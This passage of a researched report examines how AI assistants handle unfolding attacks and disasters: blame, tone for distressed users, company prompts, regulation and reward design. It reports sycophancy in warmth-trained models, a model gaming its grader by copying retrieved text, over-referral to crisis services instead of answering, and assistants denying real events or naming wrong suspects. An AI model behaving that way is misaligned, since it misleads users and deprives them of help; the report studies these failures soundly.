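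Both claims may be true, because one concerns a recent change and the other the longer record. Telling the user that "experts disagree about which side is more violent" would hide this. An assistant should give the period, the numbers and the definition behind each claim, so that the user can see how much the claims conflict.

Reporting both sides allows early criticism of people in power. But it can also help them, because an official can make a well-supported accusation look like an even dispute just by denying it.

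#### Stating what the evidence shows

An assistant that follows the evidence can say that one side is wrong. It can reject the cloud-seeding theory and still treat the effect of the job cuts as an open question. This avoids false balance better than just quoting each side.

The weakness is that the choice of evidence can be political. Phan and colleagues list ways a model can be biased without stating anything false, such as leaving out context or adding doubts to only one side's claims. The label "terrorism" is an obvious risk. Huff and Kertzer (2017), in *People are more likely to describe a violent event as terrorism*, found that Americans apply it more readily when the attacker is Muslim. In a later working paper cited by Phan and colleagues, Huff and Lucas found that language models apply it more readily to Muslim or right-wing attackers than to Christian or left-wing ones.

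Evidence tends to favour the powerful at first, because officials hold most of it. A government may have the staffing records, radio logs and body-camera footage, and can be slow to release them. If an assistant says "there is no evidence that the warning failed", many people will hear "the warning worked". The assistant should say who has the relevant records and whether they have released them.

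#### Postponing questions of blame

An assistant should wait before saying whether a private person is guilty, because false accusations do harm. Waiting also avoids false balance for a while, since the assistant presents no competing claims.

But a general rule of postponing political questions would protect governments. Officials often control when an inquiry starts and ends, and the public may have lost interest by the time it is over. Early questions can force officials to release records or fix a warning system before the next storm. People who say "this is not the time for politics" are taking a political position when they may be at fault.

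An assistant can also discuss failures early without accusing anyone. *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026) examined English-language headlines about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh. Of the 37 headlines that assigned blame, 32 blamed failures of policy or health programmes, such as shortages, and only five named individual politicians. The study covered one outbreak, and the model that sorted the headlines tended to miss blame. Still, it shows that journalists can ask what went wrong in a system before asking who is personally guilty.

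Following the evidence is the best default of these approaches, and the other two can fill its gaps. When the evidence doesn't settle who was at fault, the assistant should report who is making the accusation and what they base it on. It should postpone only the verdict, and explain what evidence is still needed to reach one.

Companies could check this by adapting Anthropic's paired requests. They could describe the same flood, staffing cuts and warnings twice, once under a Republican president and once under a Democrat, and ask who was to blame each time. If the assistant found a scandal in one case and "a complex situation" in the other, the company would know the president's party had changed the answer, because the evidence was the same.

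## What tone suits people who are frightened, grieving or angry?

An assistant should speak calmly to people in distress, begin with whatever is most useful to them, and keep its sympathy to about a sentence. Aid workers follow similar advice. In experiments, people rate comforting messages from AI highly, but find them less comforting once they know a machine wrote them. Training a model to be warmer can also make it less accurate, particularly when users are sad or believe something false.

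### What aid workers and reporters advise

Psychological first aid is practical and emotional support for someone who has very recently been through an attack, a disaster or another crisis. WHO's *Psychological first aid* (2011), a guide for field workers, stresses that it isn't counselling and that people without professional training can give it. WHO recommends it over "psychological debriefing", in which a helper asks survivors to recount what happened and how they felt, because studies found debriefing ineffective.

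Helpers first deal with basic needs, which include information as well as food and water. NCTSN's *Psychological First Aid*, an American guide, also puts immediate needs and physical safety near the start, and has separate advice on helping people with a missing relative. An assistant should therefore give the latest police instructions or a family helpline number before offering comfort. The CDC's advice to give people something useful to do supports this order.

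WHO tells helpers to listen without pressing people for their story. If a witness asks which roads are open, the assistant shouldn't reply by asking what they saw. It may still need to ask a question if the answer would change its advice, such as whether the person is somewhere safe.

The WHO guide also warns against false promises and false information. "I'm sure your brother is fine" is a false promise, because the assistant can't know that. Helpers also shouldn't exaggerate their skills, and they should recognise when someone needs more than they can offer. The guide's examples include people with life-threatening injuries, people who may hurt themselves or others, and people too upset to care for their children. An assistant should direct people in these situations to emergency or crisis services and make clear that it hasn't contacted anyone for them.

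Journalists also talk to people soon after a tragedy, but they usually want something from them. The Dart Center's *Tragedies & Journalists* (2003), a guide to covering violence, tells reporters to treat victims with the respect they would want themselves. Rees writes in *Navigating Trauma in Journalism* that people typically experience trauma as a loss of control. An assistant can give back a little control by answering what the person asked and offering further details instead of listing them all. A father who has just learned that his daughter is dead may want to know where to go, not how many other people died.

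The evidence for psychological first aid is modest. Dieltjens, Moonens and colleagues (2014), in *A Systematic Literature Search on Psychological First Aid*, looked for research the Belgian Red Cross could base its training on and found too little to develop guidelines. Wang, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *The Effectiveness and Implementation of Psychological First Aid*, reviewed 20 studies. The studies suggested that psychological first aid reduces anxiety and helps people function, but the evidence on depression and post-traumatic stress was weaker.

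The programmes also varied a lot. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* notes that they lasted from one session to two years. This makes it hard to say which part of the help works, or whether any of it would work as a typed reply from an AI assistant. The advice is still worth following because it takes little effort, and some of it, such as not making false promises, would be right even if it had no effect on anxiety.

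### Do people feel comforted by a machine?

People usually rate sympathetic messages from AI above those from humans. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), AI messages made recipients feel more heard than human messages did, but recipients felt less heard when they realised the messages came from AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that people in that experiment felt equally heard by either source when the labels were accurate.

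Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether people find a reply more empathic when they think a human wrote it. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some people that a human had written theirs. Those people found the replies more empathic and supportive. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Knowing that a reply comes from an AI may therefore matter less to people when the reply shows that it has understood their situation than when it professes to care.

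People tend to prefer empathy from a human when given a choice. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked participants to imagine painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Participants then chose whether to receive a response from a person or from ChatGPT. In the first three studies, they chose the person 57%, 58% and 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's responses higher, by 0.8 to 0.9 points out of seven in the first two studies and by about 0.2 points in the third, where the human responses had been selected for quality and some were written by trained crisis responders.

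These experiments measured how people felt about a message just after reading it. Most did not involve an emergency, and nobody had to decide whether to leave a building. *AI can help people feel heard* suggests that AI did well partly because it gave fewer practical suggestions, whereas workers giving psychological first aid begin with practical help. The different circumstances may explain this apparent conflict, since someone near an attacker needs instructions, while someone describing a painful divorce may well prefer sympathy to suggestions.

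### A condolence message written with ChatGPT

In February 2023, a gunman killed three students and seriously injured five others at Michigan State University. On 16 February, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed the college community about the shooting. A note at the bottom disclosed that ChatGPT had written the message.

In *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*, Perrotta (2023) quotes a recent graduate who saw a "sick and twisted irony" in having a computer write about community and togetherness. A student whose sister attended Michigan State called the use of ChatGPT "disgusting". Another found the message hard to take seriously because the sender hadn't taken the time to express their own thoughts or feelings.

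The message also had faults unrelated to who wrote it. It referred to "recent Michigan shootings", although there had been only one, and it mentioned Peabody only once. Much of it was about building an inclusive environment. According to The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email*, it named no university support services for students. By contrast, Teachers College, in New York, sent a message that began "I am saddened, outraged and frustrated", gave the number of dead and injured, and linked to support services.

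An associate dean apologised the next day for "poor judgment". BestColleges' *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting* reports that two associate deans stepped back from their duties during a review.

The students' complaint about effort seems to contradict Wenger and colleagues, whose participants thought AI had put more effort into its responses than people had. But those participants had asked for a response and knew where it would come from. The Vanderbilt students expected the office's staff to make an effort themselves, and a better-written email from ChatGPT wouldn't have met that expectation.

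The case therefore doesn't rule out expressing sympathy to someone who has chosen to talk to an assistant. It is more relevant when a user asks for help with a condolence message. The assistant could ask what the user remembers about the person who died, keep the draft short and check its facts. Hiding the use of AI would be dishonest. It would also be risky, because Rubin and colleagues found that people considered a message less empathic if they merely suspected that AI had helped write it.

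### What happens when developers make a model warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether a friendlier style affects a model's accuracy. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the replies to sound warmer without changing their meaning. They then trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten replies and compared each warm model with its original version on four sets of questions.

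| Test | Subject | Average rise in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The original models got 4% to 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a larger rise of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worse combinations of model and question.

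The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly. When the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after asking for the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user stated a false belief and also expressed emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

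In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, but the warm one says it is sorry they feel down and agrees that the Earth is flat. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) adds in a summary that warm models also cast doubt on the Apollo moon landings.

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other causes. The warm models mostly kept their scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, and their shorter answers explained little of the gap. The researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a "cold" (direct and unemotional) style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, caused similar but smaller and less consistent losses.

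Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of the damage to accuracy comes from retraining on ordinary conversations, whatever the tone. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations and trained three small models on it, once with warm replies and once with the original ones. Training on the original replies often did as much harm. Llama's score on TruthfulQA fell by nine points either way, and DeepSeek's score on TriviaQA fell by 14 points with the original replies but only five with the warm ones.

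This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't explain why the cold models in the Nature study kept their accuracy. Model size may be part of the reason. Shi and colleagues retrained models with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the cold models were made from larger ones, which may cope better with retraining.

Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also count against constant warmth. In a second experiment, which used examples closer to the test questions, models trained to be warm in every reply lost between nine and 23 points on a test of honesty under pressure. Models trained to match their tone to the subject lost at most eight, and one gained 20. This experiment had no tone-neutral version, but both groups learned from the same questions.

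Prompting gave a similar result. Telling GPT-4o mini to be warm throughout reduced its score on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%. It scored best on that test when told to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts.

Neither study tested the models behind today's leading assistants or included questions about breaking news, so the size of the effect in those cases is unknown. But the conditions that made warm models worse are common after an attack. Someone may write, "I'm so upset, they said there's a second gunman," and an assistant that has learned to comfort people by agreeing could confirm the rumour.

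### Four openings to the same answer

Suppose again that an assistant is answering questions about the imaginary market attack. It is 6 pm, and police have confirmed several deaths but given no motive. At 5:40 pm they opened a phone line for families. Four people ask, "Was it a terror attack?"

An onlooker adds that she is abroad and has just seen the news. She needs no comforting, and the answer can begin with the facts:

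> At 5:20 pm, police confirmed that several people had died in an attack at the market, but they gave no motive and named no suspect.

A frightened resident says that he lives two streets away and can hear helicopters. For him, the question about terrorism can wait:

> Keep away from the market, as police have asked. They have not said that the danger is over. If you see or hear a threat near you, call the emergency services now.

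The answer's second sentence may frighten him, but leaving it out would falsely reassure him. The assistant also doesn't tell him to calm down or describe his fear back to him, because clear instructions will probably steady him more.

Another user says that her brother works at the market and isn't answering his phone. The assistant can use one sentence of sympathy here, as long as it goes no further than what she has said:

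> I'm sorry you can't reach your brother. The police have a phone line for families, linked here, and can tell you what to do next. I don't know who was hurt, and an unanswered phone doesn't mean he was.

If a woman is waiting for news of a man caught up in a tragedy, saying "I'm sorry for your loss" would be a serious mistake, because she would take it to mean that he is dead. If she later writes that police have confirmed his death, the assistant can offer condolences and ask what she needs help with, without asking how he died.

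The fourth user is angry. He writes that everyone knows which group did it and that police will cover it up:

> As of their last statement at 5:20 pm, police had not given a motive or named anyone, so there is no basis yet for blaming a group. It makes sense to be angry about these killings.

In the last sentence, the assistant accepts his anger but not his theory. WHO tells helpers not to judge people for their feelings, and a lecture about prejudice would probably end the conversation. Agreeing with him could be worse. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes research in which advice from a flattering chatbot left people more convinced they were right in personal disputes. Participants also preferred the flattering models, so a company can't judge its assistant's tone by how much users like it.

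All four users should get the same account if they keep reading. Only the order and a few words of acknowledgement change.

### Ways to get the tone wrong

An accurate answer can still fail the person who asked if it is cold. If the woman looking for her brother received only "Police have confirmed several fatalities", she might reasonably take it to mean that he had died. Sending people elsewhere can also be cold, as when a frightened person asks how to stop bleeding and needs instructions. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes pointed users to crisis services instead of answering.

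Too much sympathy is also a problem, because it can delay practical help. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, found that one template fitted 83–90% of AI replies to people seeking support, and 60–83% in a second sample. The models typically restated the problem and told the person that their feelings were valid before giving advice and information. Readers rated these replies as more empathic than human ones. But in an emergency the template puts the useful part last, and someone who writes that they are hiding in a shop doesn't need that repeated back to them.

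The pattern also becomes more obvious in a longer conversation. In *MATE* (2025), participants who talked with GPT-4o complained that its validation was generic. One felt that GPT-4o was "just picking keywords" from their messages. Relatives waiting together after an attack might notice the pattern even sooner if they compared phones and found the same paragraph of sympathy.

An assistant should also avoid claiming feelings or experiences. "I'm sorry" is a convention that few people will take literally, but "I'm heartbroken" may make the reader wonder whether it is true, and "I know how you feel" is false if it implies that the assistant has lost someone. Models already seem to avoid the worst of these claims. In the first sample that Gueorguieva and colleagues studied, none of the AI replies described a personal experience, compared with 17% of the human ones.

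It is especially cruel to tell people that they are confused about something that really happened. ChatGPT and Grok both did this after the killing of Charlie Kirk, and a gentle tone would not have helped. "It sounds as though you have seen some upsetting misinformation" may be harder to bear than a blunt denial, because it treats a witness as someone who needs soothing. An assistant that finds no reports should say, "I can't find any reports of this yet, but it may have only just happened." If the user says they are nearby, it should help them get to safety without first asking for proof of the attack.

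## What do AI companies and governments ask of assistants today?

AI companies tell their assistants to admit uncertainty, treat political sides fairly and look after people in distress. But their published rules are mostly general, and none of the main ones specifies when an assistant may name a suspect. Governments require even less. The most relevant official text is a 2025 US order on truthful AI, which covers only systems that federal agencies buy.

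Companies publish their rules in two main forms. A specification or constitution describes how a model should behave in general, and developers use it in training. A system prompt instructs the model at the start of each conversation, so a company can rewrite it within hours of a mistake.

### General principles

OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). A major revision in February 2025 stressed the freedom to explore and debate "without arbitrary restrictions", while keeping guardrails against real harm (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025).

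OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives the same guidance on uncertainty for every subject, including mass killings. It asks the model to mention doubts that should affect what the user does, and it ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. On politics, it asks the model to describe the significant views fairly without giving unsupported ones equal weight. Its privacy rules protect personal details, but they do little for someone whose name has already spread widely. In October 2025 OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania. That guidance concerns mental illness rather than physical danger, such as hiding from a gunman.

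Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, relies more on explanation than on rules. Under it, Claude should match its confidence to the evidence, even if that means disagreeing with official bodies. Claude should share relevant information by default, but a hazard to other people can outweigh this. On contested questions, it should give balanced answers in neutral terms, but avoid false balance. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should always be willing to give basic safety information or point to emergency services, whatever instructions the business using the model has given.

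The last of these rules is clear enough to follow during an attack, but the others leave a lot to judgement. An assistant has to weigh the danger to an innocent man, but the constitution doesn't specify how strong the evidence against him must be.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic also publishes Claude's system prompts, which are more specific. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page in Indonesian, contains the prompt of 9 November 2026 in English. Under this prompt, when Claude can't search to check a claim about events after its knowledge cutoff of May 2026, it "neither confirms nor denies" the claim and suggests turning search on.

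An assistant that followed this rule would not have told people that Charlie Kirk was alive. Anthropic had a similar rule in place by 18 January 2026, two weeks after other companies' assistants denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured. *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) told Claude to avoid "agreeing with or denying" claims about events after its knowledge cutoff.

The November prompt also shows how a company can tell a model about a single event. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for almost three weeks to comply with American export controls. Claude Opus 5 could not have learned this in training, so Anthropic put the dates in the prompt and instructed Claude to confirm the suspension if asked. A company could add a line about a major attack in the same way, which would stop the model from calling real footage a hoax. But someone would have to keep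 the line up to date, and any mistake in it would reach every user at once.

Under the prompt's rules on distress, Claude should put a person's wellbeing ahead of "completing the task as asked" and avoid amplifying painful emotions by reflecting them back. Claude also generally shouldn't quote or paraphrase the user's message. Anthropic included this rule for politeness, but it may also be useful after an attack, because Claude is less likely to repeat a false name if the message contains one.

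The prompt contains very little about real people's reputations. Under its rules, Claude avoids creative writing about named public figures and doesn't invent quotes for them in persuasive texts. Neither rule covers false accusations against private people in factual answers.

The closest thing to a rule about motive is in the prompt for an older model. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system prompts* (2026) includes an instruction, also dated 9 November, to avoid "speculating on the motivations of anyone other than itself, unless specifically asked". The September prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has the same sentence, but the November prompt for Opus 5 does not. The exception for direct questions removes most of the protection, since people who want to know why someone attacked a crowd usually ask. The sentence is among the rules on mental health, so Anthropic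 was probably thinking of people in the user's own life, such as a boss or ex-husband.

### The missing rules on searching

Anthropic does not publish the system prompts for chats with web search turned on, the chats that matter most for an unfolding tragedy. Its *System prompts* states that the company publishes one version for each current model, used in some chats with search turned off.

In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Willison (2026) reports coming across this gap in September. Claude Fable 5.1 described a rule that he couldn't find in the published prompt. It told him that Anthropic adds separate blocks of instructions for particular tools, including guidelines on web search and citations. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one matches Anthropic's statement.

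People have also posted what they say are the hidden prompts. According to elvec1o's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the April 2026 prompt for chats with search began by ordering Claude to search before "EVERY factual question about the present-day world", regardless of its confidence. That rule would work well in the first hour after an attack, and it directly addresses the search-routing failures behind the Maduro denials. Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* shows the same order in only one of the two prompts, apparently the one for Opus 4.8. If so, Anthropic may have dropped the order from the next model's prompt or moved it elsewhere. Anthropic has not confirmed either text.

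The closest published rule is in a prompt of 30 October 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic tells the model to run a search when one could supply missing information, "rather than asking the person to do the lookup". The rule doesn't mention deaths or major incidents, or specify which sources to trust.

### Grok and Gemini

xAI keeps a public collection of prompts for its Grok chat assistant and for the @grok bot on X. In July 2025 these were short. For controversial questions that needed a search, they told Grok to find sources representing all sides and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased. For a time they also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated".

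Those instructions at least required Grok to search widely. But after an attack, distrust of the media can lead a model to posts on X, where the false names were circulating. The July prompts had no rules on naming suspects or responding to frightened or grieving users.

xAI's collection of published prompts has not always been complete either. When Grok began posting antisemitic remarks that month, xAI blamed a prompt with a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison searched the collection's history and found no such line. He pointed out that xAI was updating the collection by hand and urged the company to publish new prompts automatically.

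Google doesn't appear to publish a system prompt for Gemini or for the AI Overviews in its search engine. It describes safeguards that keep hateful, explicit or shocking material out of AI Overviews. These would stop a summary from including gore, but not from naming the wrong person in a calm sentence.

### Where rules in the same prompt pull apart

Anthropic wants Claude to say when it doesn't know something, but also to keep disclaimers and caveats "brief" and spend most of the response on the main answer. These rules are easy to follow together on most subjects, but an hour after an attack, the main answer may be what nobody knows yet. A model that kept its caveats short could write three sentences about a rumour and only half a sentence saying that police have not confirmed it.

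The rules on distress have a similar problem. When someone who mentions being distressed asks about a possible means of self-harm, such as a bridge or a weapon, Anthropic tells Claude to withhold the information and respond to the distress instead. This is a sensible precaution against suicide, but its wording also covers a terrified man who writes that he has just run from a shooting and needs to know at once whether the bridge is open. A good model would probably see the difference, though the prompt includes nothing about such emergencies.

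Anthropic also tells Claude that if a conversation "feels risky or off", it is safer to say less and keep replies short. In the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to help by default and to decline only when helping creates "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". A question about how many attackers there are and where they went could seem sinister but come from someone in the building under attack.

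On politics, treating sides alike can conflict with answering the question. Anthropic added rules on politicians between the July and November prompts in its *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026). Under these rules, Claude should treat every side with "the same effort, and the same tone". If a user asks for a criticism or a defence, Claude should make that case fully, then give the other side's strongest arguments in a few sentences.

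This is fair to the politicians because the rule works the same way for both parties, but it may give people a skewed picture of a particular disaster. Someone who asked Claude to criticise Donald Trump over the Texas flood deaths would get the critics' case at length, while a neighbour who asked for a defence would get the opposite case, and the two could come away with quite different accounts of the same flood. The prompt reduces this risk by requiring Claude to state settled facts plainly and to add no verdict on what is contested. It also allows Claude to refuse a yes-or-no answer on a contested question and explain why, which suits most questions about blame.

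### When a company switches the answer off

A company can also decide not to show an AI answer at all. This is a limit on the product, and it works even if the model would have got the facts wrong.

Google has the best-known limit of this kind. Its 2024 statement *AI Overviews* said that "we aim to not show AI Overviews for hard news topics", because freshness and accuracy matter there. A Google executive went further in May 2025 and told a news conference that the summaries were "purposefully not triggered for hard news queries". Within about a year, Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories*, which quotes the remark, reported that the summaries were appearing more often for breaking news, sometimes above the press reports.

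The limit still holds most of the time. NewzDash, a company that tracks news in search results, first found summaries on 3.9% of searches for more than 10,000 trending news terms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s AI Overviews Appear In 3.9% Of Trending News Searches, Study Finds*. By March 2026, the rate was 5.38% for breaking news and major headlines, 14.4% for national news, 16.86% for world news and over 60% for health, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026).

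Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at the Australian research centre ADM+S, found a much higher rate, with summaries on nearly half of the political and news-related searches she examined. The results probably differ because NewzDash's lowest rate was for the day's headlines, whereas a broader set of political searches would include many about background. The NewzDash figure is therefore more relevant to someone searching in the first hour after an attack.

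Google's use of the word "aims" also allows exceptions. After the Kirk shooting, one of its summaries wrongly identified a bystander as the person the FBI was looking for. Even a summary that appears in only one of 19 searches can reach many people when users across the country are searching for the same thing.

Google now combines the two formats by placing its row of press reports inside the AI summary. Search Engine Land reports that this is live for some searches on American phones. Press Gazette's *Google adds Top Stories links to many news related AI summaries* says that NewzDash finds the combined format on roughly 15% to 17% of trending-news searches that show press reports in the United States and Britain. The links make a summary easier to check, though few people click on them. However Google's policy describes the format, it puts AI text on a fair share of trending news.

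A limit on summaries doesn't cover a company's other products. Google uses AI to write its own headlines for articles in Discover, a feed that recommends articles on phones. Columbia Journalism Review found that Discover promoted an article with the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" when the article reported the opposite. The same mistake in a headline about an arrest could do serious harm.

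Apple went further than Google for a while, switching off AI summaries for all news and entertainment apps in January 2025. In December 2024, its iPhone software had condensed several BBC alerts into one summary, which falsely stated that the man accused of killing an American health insurance executive had shot himself. The summary appeared under the BBC's name, and the BBC complained. Apple brought the summaries back later in 2025 as an optional feature, with a warning that summarising may change the meaning of a headline.

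Apple was right to withdraw the feature, since it could not quickly fix the fault. The warning is a much weaker response because it leaves the checking to readers, who would have to open the article to discover that the accused man was alive.

### What governments require

An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 is the official text that comes closest to a rule for unfolding tragedies. It sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't favour ideological dogmas.

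The first principle suits the hours after an attack well. In New Orleans, the mayor and the FBI contradicted each other about whether the attack was terrorism, and a model that followed this principle would have reported the disagreement. The second is harder to apply, partly because the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, which makes its idea of neutrality contentious. The two principles can also conflict. If the evidence about a disaster favours one party's account, a supplier worried about seeming partisan may prefer a model that calls the matter uncertain.

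The order binds agencies. In December 2025, the White House budget office instructed them to put the principles into contracts, which suppliers then have to meet. The order does not apply to the public versions of ChatGPT or Grok, although a company that trains one model for both the government and the public may apply the same standards to each.

No regulator in the European Union, Britain or Australia appears to have acted against an assistant over the false answers about Kirk or Bondi Beach. The European Commission and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, both opened investigations involving Grok in January 2026, but these concerned sexualised images of real people.

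European regulators have binding rules they could use. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess and reduce risks to public debate and public security. That duty could cover Grok's public replies, but it applies to a platform's systems as a whole and doesn't set a standard for individual answers. Data protection law in the EU and Britain fits the case of the Toronto banker more closely, because it requires companies to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate and to correct or erase errors without delay. But a complaint takes months, while the worst threats come in the first few days.

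After a ruling by Britain's competition authority, Google began letting publishers in Britain keep their articles out of its AI features, Press Gazette reports. The opt-out is meant to protect publishers' interests, and it could make summaries less accurate. If the outlets with reporters at the scene opt out, the summary has to rely on weaker sources. Publishers that opt out will probably also lose their place among the press reports inside the summary.

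Australia has the least binding law on the subject. Its government abandoned a bill on online misinformation in November 2024, leaving a voluntary industry code in place when the Bondi Beach attack happened a year later.

### A suspect whom one outlet has named

Suppose a newspaper, citing an anonymous source, has named a man as the attacker, but police have not named anyone. A user writes, "Who did it? Just give me the name."

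| Text | Who follows it | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 prompt, November 2026 | Claude, in some chats without search | Neither confirm nor deny that he did it |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Claude | Weigh the use of the name against the danger to him |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 | OpenAI's models | Hedge or say nothing, depending on the odds |
| Grok prompts, July 2025 | Grok | Look for sources on all sides |
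| Google's policy on hard news | Google Search | Usually show no summary, but the newspaper's article may appear |
| US executive order, July 2025 | Suppliers to federal agencies | Acknowledge that the name is unconfirmed |

Only the first of these comes close to a definite answer, and it applies when Claude can't search. Even then, Claude could repeat a name the user supplied while declining to confirm it. The American order would allow an assistant to say "one newspaper has named him, but police have not", which is accurate but still spreads the name.

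OpenAI ranks a hedged right answer above silence and silence above a hedged wrong answer, but this ranking doesn't set how confident a model must be before it answers. In the terms of the threshold rule, a hedged right answer has some benefit b and a hedged wrong one does some harm c. The ranking establishes only that both are greater than zero, so the threshold c/(b + c) could be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Under the same ranking, a model designed mainly to inform the user could name the man at 60% confidence, and one designed mainly to protect him could wait for 99%.

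Adding a one-sentence rule against naming a suspect before police or prosecutors do would settle the case. Companies may have avoided such a rule because it gives officials control over the answer, but an exception for officials accused of misconduct would address much of that concern. Without a rule, the same model can withhold the name in one chat and give it in the next, so a determined user can get it by asking repeatedly.

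## Which norms of restraint, sourcing and tone can be trained?

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" more often when it is likely to be wrong, and they can easily change its tone. Good sourcing is harder to train, because a model that learns to give right answers doesn't automatically learn to cite the pages that support them. The experiments behind these findings used questions with settled answers. Training is harder for unfolding tragedies, because a grader has to judge whether an answer was good given what was known at the time.

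### How a written rule becomes a reward

Suppose a company wants its assistant not to name a suspect before police or prosecutors do, a rule that most published texts leave out. To train a model to follow this rule, developers need example questions, a grader and a reward, which is a score used in training to make some kinds of answer more likely.

They might start with hundreds of questions such as "Who did it?", "Was it the neighbour?" and "Just give me the name". They also need questions to which the rule doesn't apply, such as a request for the name of someone prosecutors have charged. Otherwise the model may learn to avoid names altogether. The model writes several answers to each question, and a grader, usually another language model, scores them against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and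 the others less likely.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, used rubrics to train a small model to write long research answers with citations. Their grader gives each criterion a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. Each criterion also has a weight, which can be negative, and the score is

score = (sum of weight × mark for all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights).

To grade answers to questions about an attack, a company could give a weight of 3 to current safety advice, 2 to a death toll with its source, 2 to a statement that police have not named anyone, and −10 to accusing someone without an official source. An answer that met the three positive criteria would score 7/7 = 1. If it also accused a man named in a viral post, it would score (7 − 10)/7 ≈ −0.43, below the zero for a flat refusal.

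A model can learn to score well with the grader without becoming more useful. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying retrieved text word for word, which makes citations look very precise. To counter this, they have a second model compare the answers during training and write new grading criteria, including negative ones. The second model also gets web search results, so it can check facts the grader may lack.

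On a set of questions about scientific literature, their model scored 72.3 after training on GPT-5's example answers and 88.3 after training with these rubrics. This is good evidence that written criteria can work as a reward. But scientific literature changes more slowly than breaking news, so the graders had a stable record to check against.

### Restraint

If training gives −1 to everything except a right answer, a model can't learn to prefer admitting ignorance to giving a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so training makes the model more likely to admit ignorance.

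Training with a three-level reward on factual questions, each supplied with retrieved web pages, cut wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. With a two-level reward, the model got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, so the three-level reward led to about four fewer right answers and twenty fewer wrong ones per hundred questions.

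The loss of right answers was larger on average across four sets of questions, where their share fell from 52.2% to 44.4% while the share of wrong answers fell from 47.7% to 18.8%. For claims about who carried out an attack, giving up that many right answers to avoid so many wrong ones would still be well worth it.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for "I don't know":

| Reward for "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
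|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers by 3.6 points, but it also cut right answers by 6.1 points through needless refusals. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining can cut errors without badly reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models.

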